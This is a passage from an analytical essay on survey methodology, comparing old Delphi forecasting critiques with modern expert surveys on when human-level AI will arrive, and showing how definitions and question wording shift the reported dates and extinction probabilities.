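Sackman argued that a typical Delphi item works much like an inkblot in the Rorschach test, where a psychologist shows people ten standard blots and asks what they see. The blots depict nothing in particular, so the answers reveal more about the people than about the blots. Similarly, a Delphi item describes a complicated future event in one sentence, and panelists fill in the rest from their own experience, hopes and stereotypes. Psychologists have tallied thousands of responses to the inkblots and know which are the most common, but they don't conclude that a blot is a butterfly because many people see one. Sackman thought Delphi organisers had no better reason to treat a popular date as correct.

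He illustrated this with an invented item: "When will mass information utilities become commonplace?" The answer is the sixteenth century if the phrase means printed books, the late nineteenth century if it means the telephone, the 1920s if it means radio, and the 1950s if it means television. A panelist thinking of computers that carry more information than all other media might say the mid-1970s. Another, thinking of interactive computer services in the home, might say the 1980s. A third, who counted those services as commonplace only once they were in popular use throughout the industrialised world, would choose a date after 2000.

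Sackman admitted that the example was extreme. A panelist asked in 1974 when something *will* happen would not answer with the century after Gutenberg, so the realistic answers start in the mid-1970s. Those answers still span more than 25 years, and panelists who agreed completely about the technology could differ by that much. Requiring home computer services to reach the whole industrialised world rather than one country is a small change in wording, but it moves the date by more than a decade.

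Sackman found the same problem in a study he admired, in which Baran asked a panel in 1971 about 30 information services that might reach the home. Baran usually described each service in a paragraph and asked for numerical estimates of costs and market shares. For a service that would print records of financial transactions, the panel's first estimates of the average value of a transaction ranged from one cent to $100, and their estimates of the share of the service that home subscribers would pay for ranged from none to all. Sackman blamed what Baran had left unspecified, such as government regulation and how the public would learn to use the services.

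However, a wide spread of answers doesn't prove that a question is vague. In a study published in 1938, McGregor asked people to estimate the next year's membership of the Communist Party of the United States. The middle half of the estimates ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000 among 246 people who received no information, and from 33,000 to 38,000 among 376 who saw the correct figures for earlier years. Sackman cited this as support for the inkblot theory, but party membership is a fairly clear idea, and the uninformed group's estimates varied because they didn't know how large the party was.

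AI researchers also give widely varying dates for human-level AI. The variation may come from loose definitions, ignorance of the future, or both. To find out how much the definition contributes, survey designers have to change only its wording.

### What an observer with a calendar could record

Sackman pointed out that asking how accurate Delphi is assumes an impartial observer could record the date of each forecast event. An observer could do this for the first landing on the Moon, but not for the widespread use of robot services, which the 1964 automation panel had forecast, because no one could say on which day their use became widespread. He concluded that accuracy could not be measured for most Delphi items, and that even asking about it gave the method too much credit.

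Gordon and Helmer had already admitted that they sometimes asked for the date of something that was "inherently a matter of gradual development". They also explained that items tend to stay imprecise because an exact item often has to read like a legal document, which many panelists would find repellent.

RAND's own look back at the 1964 study illustrates the difficulty. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, counted automatic translation among the predictions that had come true and added that robotics had eliminated some jobs. The automation panel had made a far more demanding forecast, that office work and services would be automated enough to displace 25% of the work force. Deciding whether this had happened by 2020 requires knowing whether a typist who found another job counts as displaced. Bauman could judge the population forecast much more firmly. The 1964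 study had suggested about 8 billion people by 2100, and the world already had 7.8 billion, so the forecast was off by about 80 years. It looks like one of the study's worst failures partly because it was stated so clearly.

Luke Muehlhauser (2019) met the same problem in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been, but found it hard to learn much because forecasters had often stated their predictions too imprecisely for anyone to judge. Even when a forecast was precise, the information needed to check it could be difficult to find. An item can therefore meet Sackman's standard in principle even if an observer lacks the records to check it.

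Some Delphi researchers avoided the problem by asking experts, years later, whether the forecast events had happened. Sackman dismissed this as validating one opinion with another. At best, such a study would show that expert opinion was stable.

This objection is sound when the item is vague, because the judges will interpret it in their own ways, just as the forecasters did. But it is too strong as a general rule, because resolution (deciding afterwards whether a forecast event has occurred) nearly always requires someone's judgement, even if only to read a thermometer. A panel can judge well if the organisers have written down beforehand what counts and left little room for interpretation.

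Sackman cited two technical forecasts from the 1960s as better models, one for NASA on output devices for communication satellites and one for the Air Force on long-endurance aircraft. Both established what existing equipment could do, stated their assumptions and expressed most of their results in numbers. The comparison is a little unfair to Delphi, because the power of a satellite transmitter is much easier to specify than the state of automation in a whole society. It suggests that a forecaster can be more precise by choosing a smaller subject, although one of the 1964 panels shows that doing so can have drawbacks.

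### The 1964 forecast of machine intelligence

The automation panel first estimated when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, a milestone at least as ambitious as human-level AI. Gordon and Helmer gave the science panel an almost identical item, and its members agreed that the event was decades away, if it ever came. The automation panel reached no such agreement, and at least about a quarter of its members answered "never".

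"Significant" could mean the cleverest, the most powerful or the most useful. For the next questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer replaced the item with a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median answer was now 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the final questionnaire, they added that "comprehends" referred to behaviour, so the machine only had to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

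The note about behaviour may explain why the upper quartile fell by 25 years while the lower quartile hardly changed. A panelist who doubted that a machine could truly understand anything would have chosen a late date or "never", and the note removed that reason for doing so. As with the heredity item, though, feedback and changes in the panel may also have affected the answers.

The item was also a favourable example. Its quartile range shrank from 40 years to 16 after one small change of wording, whereas the automation panel's repeated items typically ended with about three-quarters of their original range. Gordon and Helmer chose it to illustrate what they had hoped rewording would do, but said they could not point to a general pattern of success. Rewording did not bring the science panel to agreement on the link between brain and computer. Gordon and Helmer suspected that members had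 read the original item in different ways, so they specified a direct electromechanical connection. The panel still did not converge, so members probably disagreed at least partly about the future itself.

The IQ forecast has come true on any ordinary reading, though the date is harder to judge. No machine of 1990 or 2000 could read an ordinary IQ test and score above 150, but the AI systems of 2026 can read English and diagrams and solve reasoning problems far harder than those on such tests. The event probably happened in the mid-2020s, so the final median was about 35 years too early. The earlier version of the item, without the note on behaviour, had produced an upper quartile of 2025, which was close to the truth. The final wording increased agreement among the panelists but moved most of their forecasts further from the actual date.

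Even this carefully worded item would leave observers unsure when the forecast had come true. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 but don't all use the same spread of scores. If scores follow the normal curve, about one person in 2,300 scores above 150 on a scale with a standard deviation of 15, compared with about one in 54 on Cattell's scale, which has a standard deviation of 24. A machine could therefore meet the forecast on one standard test years before it did on another. Judges would also have to decide whether to accept a machine trained on similar questions.

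More seriously, the rewording changed the event the panel was forecasting. Scoring above 150 on a test doesn't make a machine the most significant intelligence on earth, and nobody now dates the arrival of human-level AI to the day a program first scored that high. Yet when Gordon and Helmer summarised the world of 2000, they wrote of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" without mentioning the test. Anyone who read only the summary could easily imagine a much more capable machine than the panel had been asked about.

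### How the AI surveys define their goal

Organisers of AI surveys have mostly defined human-level AI by the work it could do rather than by intelligence tests. This is useful to planners, who care more about jobs than test scores, but the definitions are not interchangeable. The table compares the one Müller and Bostrom used in 2012–13, the one Baobao Zhang and colleagues used in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, and the two in ESPAI.

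| Definition | How much of human work | Standard of performance | Must it be cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, high-level machine intelligence | Most professions | At least as good as a typical human | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, human-level machine intelligence | Almost all economically relevant tasks, meaning more than 90% | Better than the median person paid to do the task | No |
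| ESPAI, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes |
| ESPAI, full automation of labour (FAOL) | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Yes |

Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differs from the one used in ESPAI. Machines that could do 60% of professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but fall far short of ESPAI's, which requires them to do "every task". The last few tasks may also take a disproportionate share of the time. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave 33 of the 39 narrower tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, yet the even-chance date for HLMI was 24 years away. A reader who compares the two surveys' dates without comparing their definitions might mistake a change in the question for a change in researchers' views about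 AI.

The standard of comparison matters as well. Most people can't remove an appendix, so if "a typical human" means any ordinary person, a machine could match that standard in surgery without being competent at it. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical surgeon, but respondents had to infer that. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by specifying the median person who is paid for the task.

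ESPAI's definition is looser in one respect. Müller and Bostrom described a single system that could carry out most professions, whereas ESPAI refers to "unaided machines" in the plural. A large collection of specialised programs and robots could therefore satisfy ESPAI's definition even if none of them met Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence. Some researchers may think this route to automation is more likely than a general-purpose machine, and they would give the two surveys different dates for that reason alone.

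The condition about cost means that ESPAI's respondents must also forecast wages and the prices of chips and electricity. A machine that outperforms every surgeon but costs more than a surgeon doesn't count. Wages differ greatly between countries, and the definition doesn't specify which workers the machines must undercut.

AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, and gave jury service as an example. This sensibly keeps the forecast from depending on whether the law will ever allow machines on juries, but respondents must decide for themselves how far the exclusion extends. Some patients want a human nurse, for example, and some football fans want human players. A researcher who excludes such work could expect HLMI much sooner than one who doesn't, even if they agree about what machines will be able to do.

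The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" makes the milestone even harder to observe. Companies might go on employing people after machines could do every task, perhaps because of laws, habit or a shortage of robots. An observer therefore could not date the milestone from employment figures and would have to establish what machines could do if someone used them. One task that machines still failed at would be enough to show that HLMI had not arrived, but nobody could show directly that it had, because no demonstration can cover every task.

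Sackman's comparison with inkblots would still be too harsh. Nobody could think that the telephone satisfies ESPAI's definition, and respondents who disagree about nurses or wages still agree on most of what human-level AI would be. These definitions describe human-level AI fairly clearly, but they don't provide a way to identify the year it arrives.

### Every task, but not every job

ESPAI directly tests how well respondents understand human-level AI, because its organisers describe it in two ways. They ask some respondents when machines will be able to do every task, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. The dates below, reported by Grace and colleagues, are when the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance.

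| Survey | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order is the reverse of what the definitions imply. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come at the same time as HLMI or sooner, not two or three generations later, and the chance that it has arrived by any given year should be at least as high as the chance that HLMI has.

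Different people answered the two questions, so no one need have contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views about AI. In 2023 the smaller group, which answered the FAOL question, had 774 members. With groups this large, chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 69 years, especially as similar gaps appeared in 2016 and 2022. Something in the questions must have produced most of the gap.

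Grace and colleagues say that they do not know why the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions differed. If the two questions refer to the same event, they call the difference a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused by how a question is asked. They also mention that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those who answered about FAOL may have allowed for war or some other disaster.

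The survey's figures make this explanation unlikely. The HLMI forecast reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it was probably around 30% in 2037. The FAOL forecast for 2037 was only 10%. If both groups had the same view of the technology, and a disaster would prevent full automation entirely, respondents would have to put the chance of such a disaster by 2037 at about two in three to bring 30% down to 10%. A few may have been that pessimistic, but it is hard to believe that the average respondent was.

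The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just written that machines won't replace judges until 2100 can hardly then say that they will be able to do every job by 2050. Respondents to the HLMI question weren't prompted to look for the hardest case.

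If this explanation is right, the HLMI date deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because "every task" includes the hardest ones, and people who don't stop to think about them will give dates that are too early. People who concentrate on one difficult occupation may also become too pessimistic about automating it. AI Impacts could find out how much the earlier questions matter by giving some respondents the FAOL question alone and asking others to name the hardest task before they answer about HLMI.

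Respondents may also think that a job is more than its tasks. The word "task" may bring to mind the short, self-contained problems on which researchers often test AI, while "occupation" may suggest a surgeon who deals with frightened patients, argues with colleagues and takes responsibility for mistakes. Taken literally, "every task" includes all of that too. The FAOL question even sets a slightly lower bar, since it requires only that machines "could be built" to do the work. Yet the FAOL dates were much later, which suggests that many respondents answered from a general impression of the phrase. "Full automation of labour" may also have made them picture an economy without workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. These misunderstandings are much narrower than the ones in Sackman's example, but they are of the same type.

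Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. At the same pace, the remaining distance would take a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't prove that the HLMI date is better, because each researcher considered a single area, such as computer vision, and all areas must reach human level before machines can do every job. The calculation also ignores any acceleration, which would make the date earlier.

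The gap is also much narrower at the 10% level, which the forecasts reached in 2027 and 2037. A government preparing for human-level AI to arrive early would therefore draw similar conclusions from either question. Its conclusions would differ if it planned around the date given a 50% chance, because a different wording could have moved that date by most of a century.

### A scenario with the panel as judge

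LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, approached the problem of definition differently. Its organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Because no instrument could measure which scenario had come about, they asked members to forecast what share of the panel would later choose each one as the best match for what had happened.

The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. In November 2025 critics pointed out that the panelists had forecast a vote, and the institute corrected its description. The correction matters because a forecast vote share can differ a good deal from a probability.

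Suppose a panelist thinks the chance of rapid progress is *p*. If it happens, the panelist expects a share *a* of colleagues to recognise it. If it doesn't, the panelist expects a share *b* to choose the rapid scenario anyway, because they read the description differently or overestimate AI. The panelist should then forecast that a share *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* will choose the rapid scenario. This is sure to equal *p* only if every panelist always chooses the right scenario, so that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.

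If *a* is 70% and *b* is 10%, a panelist who gives rapid progress a 5% chance should forecast a share of 13%, and one who gives it a 50% chance should forecast 40%. Treating these shares as probabilities of rapid progress would more than double the first panelist's estimate and lower the second's by 10 percentage points. The size of the error depends on how much the panelists expect one another to disagree, which readers can't tell from the answers alone.

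The institute's question settles a forecast by asking experts again, a design Sackman would have recognised. But in the form its panelists received, the question passes his test, because an observer can count the votes on a given day and see whose forecast was closest. It is a precise question about the panel's future opinion but a weaker guide to the future of AI. The 1964 panel likewise gained precision by forecasting a test score instead of intelligence, which its members had first considered.

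### Narrower milestones

The 39 narrower tasks in ESPAI are closer to what Sackman wanted. They include beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, winning the Putnam mathematics competition, and running a five-kilometre city race on two legs faster than a human. Judges might argue about details, such as how often the robot may recharge, but they would agree on most cases. Other tasks are more subjective, and people will differ about what makes a good high-school history essay or whether a new song could pass for one by Taylor Swift.

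Even the clearest of these tasks is hard to date, because respondents forecast when it will become feasible. Grace and colleagues define a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. If a laboratory builds a laundry-folding robot in 2028, the task was feasible by then, but it may have been feasible since 2025 without anyone trying. If nobody succeeds, the task may be too hard, or the laboratories may have chosen to work on other things. An organiser who wanted to score the forecasts could instead ask for the date of the first public demonstration, but respondents would then have to predict what laboratories will choose to work on.

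Grace and colleagues have a reasonable answer to complaints about their survey's broader questions. They offer the forecasts as "one important piece of the puzzle", not as a reliable guide to the truth. They describe human-level AI in two ways, publish the dates for both, and point out a gap between them that they can't explain. AI Impacts can at least measure the inconsistency, although it still has to decide which date to put in the headline.

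Narrow milestones can't replace the broader question. A machine that folds laundry and wins at poker may be no nearer to running a hospital, and there is no agreed way to judge from 39 such milestones whether AI has reached human level. Sackman suggested a middle course when he argued that a complex item often deserves its own questionnaire. For human-level AI, organisers could ask separately about physical work, costs and the occupations likely to be automated last, and state which jobs they exclude. The questions that lead up to FAOL do this in a modest way, by asking respondents about particular occupations before asking for a date for all of them. That date was 69 years later than the one from the single question about every task.

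## How far does the wording of a question move the answer?

ESPAI's two dates for human-level AI come from questions that may describe different events. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter has to keep the event fixed and change only what surrounds it. McGregor did this in his 1938 study of Communist Party membership. Besides the uninformed and correctly informed groups, he had a third group that saw past figures five times too high.

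| Past figures shown | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Correct | 33,000 to 38,000 |
| Five times too high | 160,000 to 180,000 |

The misled group's estimates were nearly five times those of the correctly informed group. Forecasters ought to use past figures, and the misled group had no reason to doubt theirs. Its members also agreed with one another just as closely. The quartile range was about 12% of its midpoint in the misled group and 14% in the correctly informed one, so an outsider who saw only the answers could not have told which group had the wrong figures.

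Sackman wanted organisers to give panelists baseline statistics, so that everybody would forecast from the same account of the present. McGregor's correctly informed group shows how much guesswork this can remove, but the misled group shows the danger of supplying wrong information. ESPAI has a small example of this danger in its task of recognising an object after seeing a single picture of it. The task description says that "currently" deep networks often need hundreds of examples, citing papers from 2015 and 2016. The note was still there in 2023, as the task list printed by Grace and colleagues shows. The organisers had a good reason to leave old items alone, because any change would spoil comparisons between surveys. Everyone who received the task also received the note, so it is unknown whether the note led anyone to forecast a later date.

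Weaver complained that Delphi studies never checked whether the wording or order of their items affected the answers. Gordon and Helmer reworded items in 1964, but the whole panel saw the new version, along with feedback from the previous round. ESPAI's organisers instead give different versions of a question to randomly chosen people at the same time, as McGregor did.

### Years or probabilities

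A forecast of when something will happen can be drawn as a curve showing the probability that it will have happened by each year. Respondents to a fixed-probabilities question are given three probabilities and estimate the year when the curve reaches each one, while respondents to a fixed-years question are given three years and estimate the probability for each.

The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire has two versions of its question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The first asks "How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. The second asks how likely HLMI is to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Both define HLMI the same way and tell respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. A person with a settled forecast should therefore give answers that lie on the same curve of probability over time, whichever version they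 receive.

AI Impacts randomly assigns equal numbers of respondents to each version, and each respondent sees the same version for every milestone. A large difference between the two groups' answers is therefore unlikely to reflect different views about AI, as with the questions about HLMI and full automation.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports median forecasts for HLMI that differ with the wording of the question. Respondents asked for years gave medians of 15 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 40 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. Those asked for probabilities gave medians of 1% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 40. Someone who answered both versions and gave the median answer every time would therefore have put the chance of HLMI within 40 years at 50% in the first version and 30% in the second. In the second version, the median probability rises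 by one percentage point a year between years 20 and 40. At that pace it would reach 50% after 60 years, 20 years later than in the first version.

The evidence from 2016 alone was not overwhelming. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) compared individual forecasts while adjusting for respondents' sex, seniority, citations and region. Its estimate implies that people asked for years put HLMI about 29% nearer than people asked for probabilities, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 49%. The same difference appeared in the next two surveys. The figures below are the number of years until the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI. Those for 2022 come from a post by Grace (2022), and those for 2023 from the later paper by Grace and colleagues.

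| Survey | People asked for years | People asked for probabilities | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 | 46 | 37 |
| 2023 | 17 | 34 | 24 |

In 2023 the two groups had 875 and 837 members, and one group's predicted date was twice as far away as the other's. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, by a former employee of AI Impacts, puts the difference at about 20 years in all three surveys.

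This is more than the 13 years by which the overall date moved between 2022 and 2023, but the table suggests that wording didn't cause that movement. The forecast became 12 years shorter both among people asked for years and among people asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues tested the change within the first group and found it far too large to be due to chance. Because wording had a big effect on the date but hardly any on the trend, ESPAI is much better evidence that researchers' HLMI forecasts moved earlier than it is of when they expect HLMI.

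The size of the effect also depends on the milestone. These are the 2016 medians from AI Impacts for HLMI and for several occupations:

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance, from people asked for years | Chance, from people asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% in 10 years |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30% in 10 years, 60% in 20 |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% in 20 years, 50% in 50 |
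| HLMI | 40 | 30% in 40 years |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% in 50 years |

The two groups gave the same answer for truck drivers, but for AI researchers one group put the chance at 50% and the other at 10% over the same period. The effect seems to be larger for more remote events. AI Impacts also saw it in earlier tests on paid online workers, so it isn't limited to experts.

### Thinking about particular jobs first

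A much larger difference appears when respondents consider particular occupations first. In 2016, when people were asked directly how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 40. When people first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, and were then asked about the automation of all occupations, the median was 90. Among people asked for probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for those asked directly and 0.01% for those asked about occupations first. AI Impacts points out that this is a factor of a thousand, but the ratio exaggerates the disagreement because the second figure is so close to zero. Both groups thought the event unlikely, and their medians were about ten percentage points apart.

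This is not a clean test of order, because the final question changes as well, from every task to every occupation. But the dates that respondents had just given for one of the last occupations to go contain a strong hint that order matters. These are the 2016 medians for people asked for years:

| Question | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the last occupations to be automated | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
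| Full automation of labour | 50 years | 90 years | 200 years |

The second row nearly matches the first. The two answers also moved together in later surveys. Among people asked to give years, the average date (excluding extreme answers) for the last occupation came about 32 years closer between 2022 and 2023. The date for full automation came about 38 years closer, and the date for HLMI only 12.

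If respondents carry the first answer over to the second, the date for full automation depends heavily on which job comes to mind. In 2023 the largest group of suggestions (91) fell under computing and mathematics, and the next largest (77) under the sciences. Many respondents therefore chose work similar to their own, and they may know much less about what makes a plumber or a midwife hard to replace than about the difficulties of their own field.

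*High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* suggests that examples may also affect the answers about HLMI. People who are unsure what "every task" covers may treat the narrow tasks they have just seen as typical, and most of those tasks looked achievable fairly soon. AI Impacts chooses each person's four tasks at random, so its existing data amount to a randomized experiment. If examples matter, people who received harder tasks should have given later dates for HLMI.

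However, this can't be the main reason for the gap between HLMI and full automation. In 2016, according to Grace and colleagues, the gap was already 75 years, even though the questions about HLMI came near the start of the survey and the narrow tasks near the end. If examples are responsible for the gap, they are more likely to be the occupations.

### Three questions about extinction

ESPAI also varies its questions about whether AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. In 2023, each respondent received one of three versions. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts, and the last column comes from Grace and colleagues.

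| What the question asks about | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Yet it received the higher median, as it had in 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offers two explanations. One is noise, because only about 150 people answered each version that year. The other is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. People losing control of AI is easier to imagine than unspecified "advances",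 so it may seem more likely.

Noise became a less convincing explanation in 2023, when 1,321 people answered the first version, 661 answered the second, and the medians were again 5% and 10%. But the doubling of the median exaggerates the difference. People like round numbers, so a rise from 47% to 51% in the share who answer 10% or more can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. With groups of this size, a difference of at least four percentage points in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The effect is probably real, since it has now appeared twice, but it is small. In the third version, adding a deadline made the event seem slightly less likely to respondents, as logic requires.

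A bigger discrepancy involves a question that the organisers did not design as a fourth version. They asked everybody to suppose that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. Extinction is only one kind of extremely bad outcome, yet the same people's answers to the three direct questions had means of 14% to 19%.

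Some respondents may think that humanity could lose power to machines without the result being extremely bad. A simpler explanation is that people dividing 100% among five outcomes have to leave room for the other four, while people asked only about extinction don't have to think about them. Most of the difference must come from people with high estimates, because the median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as for two of the direct questions.

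Other changes of wording make almost no difference. AI Impacts listed examples of AI safety research before asking how much society should prioritise it. In 2023, half the respondents were given an extra example about bias in AI, and the two halves gave practically identical answers. The question asks what people want, on a scale from "much less" to "much more", and most researchers can probably answer it without coming up with a number on the spot.

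### Percentages or odds

The most extreme result comes from members of the public. In a 2023 study published by the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger and colleagues asked college graduates how likely humanity was to become extinct by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%, or 1 in 20. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first median is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues report that estimates of the risk from AI in particular differed by a factor of nearly a million.

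Two things changed at once here, the answer format and the examples, and either could have mattered. People asked for a percentage usually think in whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1. To express 1 in 15 million they would have to write 0.0000067%, which few people would think of doing. The examples show what small probabilities look like, but they also suggest that extinction belongs in the same class as lightning strikes. McGregor's figures also gave people information while steering their answers.

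The extra help respondents had does not by itself make the lower answer the better one. At about the same time, Karger and colleagues asked 88 superforecasters for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and their median was 0.38%. That is about one-thirteenth of the public's percentage answer for extinction from all causes, but around 57,000 times its answer in odds. If the superforecasters were even roughly right, the examples moved the public's answer from too high to far too low.

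ESPAI asks its extinction questions in percentages, and none of its versions uses odds. Grace and colleagues think that researchers' knowledge of AI and mathematical training may make them less suggestible than the public. They add that the respondents who had thought most about the subject gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, whereas one would expect lower ones if practice with small probabilities brought estimates down. But they acknowledge that people who already worry about AI are likely to think about it more, so this comparison can't settle the matter. Asking a random subset of researchers for odds would settle it. Until someone does, we don't know whether ESPAI's median of 5% depends on having asked for a percentage.

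### What might cause the differences

The wording of a question would not change the answers if respondents were reporting a forecast they had already worked out. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* concludes that AI researchers don't seem to answer from a consistent model of the future. If so, they put together an answer when asked, using whatever the question provides.

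Psychologists call one version of this anchoring, in which a number already in view pulls the estimate towards it. McGregor's experiment resembles anchoring but is a poor test of it, because his respondents had good reason to take the figures as information. Anchoring could explain the difference between ESPAI's two versions if respondents fill in the three boxes from top to bottom and each answer stays too close to the one before. People asked for years would start with a small number of years, people asked for probabilities would start with a small probability, and neither group would go far enough up. The first group's dates would then be too early and the second group's too late.

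This fits the direction of the effect and some of the detail. In the 2016 medians for HLMI, the two versions were about five years apart at the 10% level and about 20 years apart at the 50% level. For truck drivers, the two groups gave the same chance for 10 years, but for 20 years one group said 90% and the other 75%. This is still only a guess, which AI Impacts could test by reversing the order of the boxes for some respondents, so that they begin with the 90% chance or the most distant year.

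Another possibility is that some people misread the fixed-years question. It asks for the chance that HLMI exists within 10, 20 and 40 years, so the probabilities should never fall as the period gets longer. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded answers from about 200 people whose probabilities did fall. Some of the same people had given other answers that added up to 100%, and the organisers discarded those too. These respondents had apparently treated the years as separate periods and divided the probability among them, as Gordon and Helmer had asked their panel to do in 1964.

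The organisers could catch this mistake only when it was visible in the answers. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of HLMI in the first ten years, 20% in the next ten and 30% in the twenty after that. They should enter 10%, 30% and 60%. If they misread the question and enter 10%, 20% and 30%, the answers look normal, but the chance after 40 years is half what it should be. Every undetected mistake like this makes the fixed-years forecast later. The discarded answers came from about 7% of the people who answered questions about milestones, so the error was not rare, but nobody knows how many others made it undetected.

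The range of the answer scale might also matter. A fixed-probabilities question asks when HLMI will be 90% likely, which assumes that it eventually will be. Respondents who doubt this have to write "never", and some may put down a large number instead. With a fixed-years question, they can enter low probabilities. However, if respondents treated the years offered as a hint about when to expect HLMI, a fixed-years scale ending at 40 years should lead them to expect it sooner, but the fixed-years version produces later dates.

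ESPAI's other milestone questions use 10, 20 and 50 years, but its HLMI question uses 40 instead of 50 because of an error in 2016, which the organisers kept for consistency. They could have measured the effect of this difference by giving half the respondents 40 years and half 50. Critics of LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress raised a related worry, that offering three scenarios could itself anchor the panel. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, but a different set of scenarios might have produced another figure.

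Breaking an event into parts can move estimates in either direction, depending on the event. Full automation requires machines to master every occupation, so each job a respondent thinks of is another obstacle and makes the estimated date later. Extinction could happen in any of several ways, so naming one of them makes it easier to imagine and may raise the estimated probability. The measured effect for automation is large, but the questions being compared also define the event differently. The comparison for extinction is cleaner and shows only a slight effect.

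Misreading and anchoring seem the most likely explanations for the difference between the answers to ESPAI's two versions of the question, and both may contribute. Grace and colleagues cite earlier work by Wallsten and others that found differences between the two ways of asking on topics outside AI, so the strangeness of human-level AI is not the only cause.

### What averaging can and cannot do

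ESPAI's organisers have a good answer to Weaver because they looked for effects of wording, found them and published them. The 1964 study did not isolate such effects. The median for chemical control over heredity moved from 1993 to 2000 after Gordon and Helmer switched from asking for probabilities to asking for years, but they had also narrowed the item and given the panel feedback. The switch may have had no effect, or a large one that something else outweighed.

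In its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts complains that people underestimate how robust its surveys are, and partly blames its own terse account of the 2022 survey. The complaint is fair about wording. A survey that found a difference of 17 years between two versions of a question is no worse than one that, like Müller and Bostrom's poll, used a single version and so could not measure the effect of wording.

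Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which version of the question leads to more accurate forecasts, so they gave the two equal weight, and later surveys have done the same. Whether averaging helps depends on why the answers differ. If people adjust their answers too little from one box to the next, one version gives dates that are too early and the other gives dates that are too late, so the average may be better than either. If people misread the fixed-years question, only that version is distorted, and the headline date keeps part of the distortion. Averaging also wouldn't help if both versions were wrong in the same direction.

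The 24 years reported for HLMI in 2023 is also a number that neither group gave. It depends on AI Impacts having divided the respondents equally. If three-quarters of them had been asked for years, the same opinions would have produced an earlier date. Polls before ESPAI generally asked for years, so the comparable ESPAI result is the one from the half who were also asked for years, which in 2023 was 2040 rather than 2047.

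Forecasts for the narrower tasks may eventually show which version of the question to prefer. Some respondents answer each version, and as the dates pass, AI Impacts can see which group came closer. But the two versions differ least on near events such as the automation of truck driving, and a version that does well over ten years may not do well over forty. The choice matters most for distant milestones, and those forecasts can't be checked for a long time.

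Grace and colleagues write that if seemingly unimportant changes of wording lead to large changes in the answers, even the combined answer to any one question may be a poor guide to the truth. This is a stronger admission than most Delphi organisers made, and it applies to the 2023 survey's own headline forecast. The survey produced two dates for a 50% chance of HLMI, 2040 from people asked for years and 2057 from people asked for probabilities, and nothing in it shows which is closer to what researchers believe.

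## Who answers these surveys, and whom do they represent?

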